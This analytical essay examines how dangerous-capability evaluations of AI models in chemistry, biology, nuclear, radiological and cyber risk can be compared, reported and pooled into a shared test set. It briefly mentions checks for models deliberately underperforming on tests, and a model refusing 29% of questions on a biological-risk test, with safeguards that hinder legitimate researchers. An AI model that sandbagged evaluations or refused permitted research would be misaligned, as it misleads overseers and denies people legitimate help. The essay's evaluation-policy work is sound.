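A model that passes the biology test is about as likely to be dangerous in chemistry as one that passes the chemistry test. But a failed test is much less reassuring when it comes from another domain. A model that fails the biology test is about twelve times as likely to be dangerous in chemistry as one that fails the chemistry test, because 15% of the models that are dangerous in chemistry fail the biology test.

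The drug-discovery model that Urbina and colleagues modified to design toxic molecules is an extreme case of narrow capability, because it would have failed any test of written reasoning. General tests can rule out danger only for models with broad training, and even then, data filtering or specialised training can make a model more or less capable in one domain than in the others.

OpenAI groups biological and chemical threats in one category. If a model reaches High in biology, OpenAI builds safeguards against both, so overestimating its chemistry capability does limited harm. The grouping is riskier when a model falls short of High in biology but could give serious help with chemistry. Filtering hazardous biology out of the training data, as OpenAI did for gpt-oss, makes this case more likely.

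Anthropic makes a similar inference about automated research. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* sets a threshold for models that could automate the work of large research teams in fields such as energy, robotics, weapons development and AI. For now, Anthropic tests only AI research, because it probably suits current models best and is easier to assess. If models reach the threshold in AI research first, a model that falls short of it there gives good evidence that it can't yet automate weapons research. The assumption that AI research comes first seems plausible, since coding gives faster feedback than laboratory work. But a model trained heavily on chemistry or biology could reach the threshold in weapons research first.

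### Nuclear weapons and classified knowledge

OpenAI gives two reasons for not tracking nuclear weapons. Building a working weapon requires classified expertise, so researchers can't fully study it outside a classified setting. An attacker also needs fissile material and specialised equipment, which are hard to get. OpenAI tracks a risk only if it can measure the relevant capability. Nuclear weapons seem to fail that requirement more clearly than OpenAI's other requirements, since OpenAI considers nuclear risks severe.

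Unclassified physics questions might rule out the weakest models, because a model that can't do ordinary nuclear physics is unlikely to help with weapon design. The leading models do well on graduate-level science, so they would mostly pass a physics test, and passing wouldn't show how dangerous they are. The missing information concerns the step from published physics to a working weapon, which governments classify.

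A radiological test would be an even weaker substitute for a nuclear one, because it would leave out the hardest stages of a nuclear programme. In Amazon's trial, the model passed the threshold for material uplift in the radiological scenario but not in the nuclear scenario, even though the latter involved only smuggling.

Classification is also a poor reason to leave radiological weapons out of evaluations. Evaluators can learn a lot about radiological capability from unclassified tasks, and Amazon has run a trial on such tasks. OpenAI says its work on nuclear risks also informs its work on radiological ones, and that it will prioritize nuclear research because the potential harm is greater. That may justify researching nuclear risks first, but it doesn't prevent OpenAI from testing radiological capability in the meantime.

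Government specialists could do the classified part of nuclear evaluations. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains the United States' nuclear warheads and has worked with Anthropic on assessing its models, is the natural partner there. Specialists with clearance can write questions that a company can't see and judge answers that its staff couldn't grade. The company may need only a verdict and advice on safeguards. But outsiders can't check a secret test or compare its result with scores in biology or cyber.

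Without such a test, a developer can still add safeguards. OpenAI already trains its models to refuse high-risk questions about building nuclear and radiological weapons and checks that they do. For other threats, OpenAI has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold because it couldn't rule out that it had. The same caution would favour strong nuclear safeguards on any model with advanced general abilities, but OpenAI has no nuclear threshold that would require them.

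### Reporting results that readers can compare

Outsiders can study cross-domain prediction only if developers explain how they ran their tests. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, proposed a reporting standard for chemical and biological benchmarks after consulting 23 experts from government, companies, universities and civil society. They ask developers to explain:

- which threat a test concerns, and what result would suggest or rule out danger
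- how many questions it has, their type, and who or what graded the answers
- which version of the model they tested, with which safeguards, and how they tried to bring out its full ability
- the scores, with their uncertainty and the number of runs
- how people performed, or why a human comparison wasn't suitable
- what they concluded, and what evidence would have changed their minds

These details would make several comparisons between domains easier to interpret. Reflection AI let models reason before answering biology questions but not chemistry questions, and readers can account for that only because the company disclosed it. Benchmarks with the same name can also differ. McCaslin and colleagues point out that OpenAI changed ProtocolQA from multiple-choice to open-ended questions for its o3 model, so OpenAI's scores can't be compared directly with Amazon's.

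When publishing certain details could help an attacker, McCaslin and colleagues suggest that the developer give those details to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and publish a statement from that body. This could also work for nuclear evaluations if the body has the necessary clearance.

The standard measures how well developers report their tests, not whether they chose the right ones. A developer could describe five biology tests perfectly and still provide no evidence about chemistry. McCaslin and colleagues think extending the standard to cyber and other domains would be relatively straightforward. For grouped thresholds, an extended version should also cover which domains the developer tested and why it thinks the results apply to the others.

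The checklist item that developers should include forecasts of near-term performance in their reports could directly improve what we know about predicting capability across domains. If a developer also used its biology results to forecast a chemistry score, and published the forecast before running the chemistry test, readers could see how large the error was. A few dozen such forecasts from different developers would be more useful than another correlation calculated after the fact.

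### A shared set of tests with additions for each domain

Published results often differ between domains because the tests differ. The evidence favours a shared set of tests with the same form in every domain, plus additional tests for obstacles specific to one domain.

| Part of the assessment | The same in every domain | Added for particular domains |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Question format, scoring and comparison with experts | Specialist facts, including any that the developer tried to filter out |
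| Troubleshooting | A written procedure with an error to find and explain | Scaling up in chemistry, living material in biology |
| Long tasks | Time limit, budget and quality of the tools | Simulated laboratories in biology, isolated networks in cyber |
| Willingness | The same treatment of refusals and the same checks for deliberate underperformance | Safeguards specific to that threat |

Claude Opus 5's results suggested that a task's length may matter as much as its subject. Evaluators could use the shared part of the evaluations to test this by giving the same model short and long tasks in both chemistry and cyber. They could then see whether the model was weak in one subject or in long tasks generally.

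Evaluators cannot match the tests exactly across domains, because a laboratory task has to be simulated or leave out the hands-on work. They could at least measure difficulty the same way, by recording how long experts in each field take and how many succeed. For radiological and nuclear weapons, the public part of the test could cover planning and unclassified science, and a government body could add the rest.

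A shared set of tests would take time to produce reliable correlations. With results from 30 models, a measured correlation of 0.73 would be compatible with a true value from about 0.50 to 0.86. Pooling results from several developers would narrow that range, but models derived from the same base shouldn't count as independent data points.

Evaluators would also need to keep checking any rule they find, because a change in training can break it. Developers could reduce this risk by retesting every domain after a major change, even if general benchmark scores stay almost the same.

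### The cost of more tests

More tests take time from experts, who are already scarce. OpenAI says it now releases models more often and therefore needs tests that scale, with occasional deeper studies to check them. A chemist who spends a month writing test questions can't spend that month on safeguards. If biology carries the greatest risk, an extra chemistry test could make the public less safe by delaying work on biology.

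Evaluators can avoid much of this cost. Once specialists have written a question set, running it on another model is cheap, so evaluators could run the question sets for every domain on each major release. They could then reserve expert red-teaming and trials with people for models with surprising scores or large gains, and for a few models chosen at random. They would probably learn more from a first chemistry troubleshooting test than from a sixth biology test, because they know much less about models' capability in chemistry.

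The possible harm is also large compared with the cost of testing. With the trigger at the average, about 2% of the models that the screen clears are dangerous in the second domain. If checking each cleared model cost $1.9 million, as much as the laboratory trial with novices, the developer would spend about $95 million for each dangerous model it found. If a missed model could lead to $100 billion in damage, that spending would be worthwhile if finding the model reduced the chance of the damage by at least 0.1 percentage points. A question set costs far less, so a much smaller reduction would justify it.

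This calculation assumes that the test works and that its result changes what the developer does. A developer that already applies the same strong safeguards to chemistry and biology gains less from a separate chemistry test. It could skip the test and treat every advanced model as dangerous in both domains. But safeguards use compute and hinder legitimate researchers. Constantin puts the compute overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%, and GPT-6 Astra refused 29% of the questions on one biological-risk test.

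Time may be a tighter constraint than money. The laboratory trial took more than a year, and no developer will delay each release that long. The slowest studies can still help if researchers run them on one model and use the results to learn which quick tests predict real uplift in each domain. Developers could then use those tests on later models, and repeat the slow study when a model is much more capable than the one studied.
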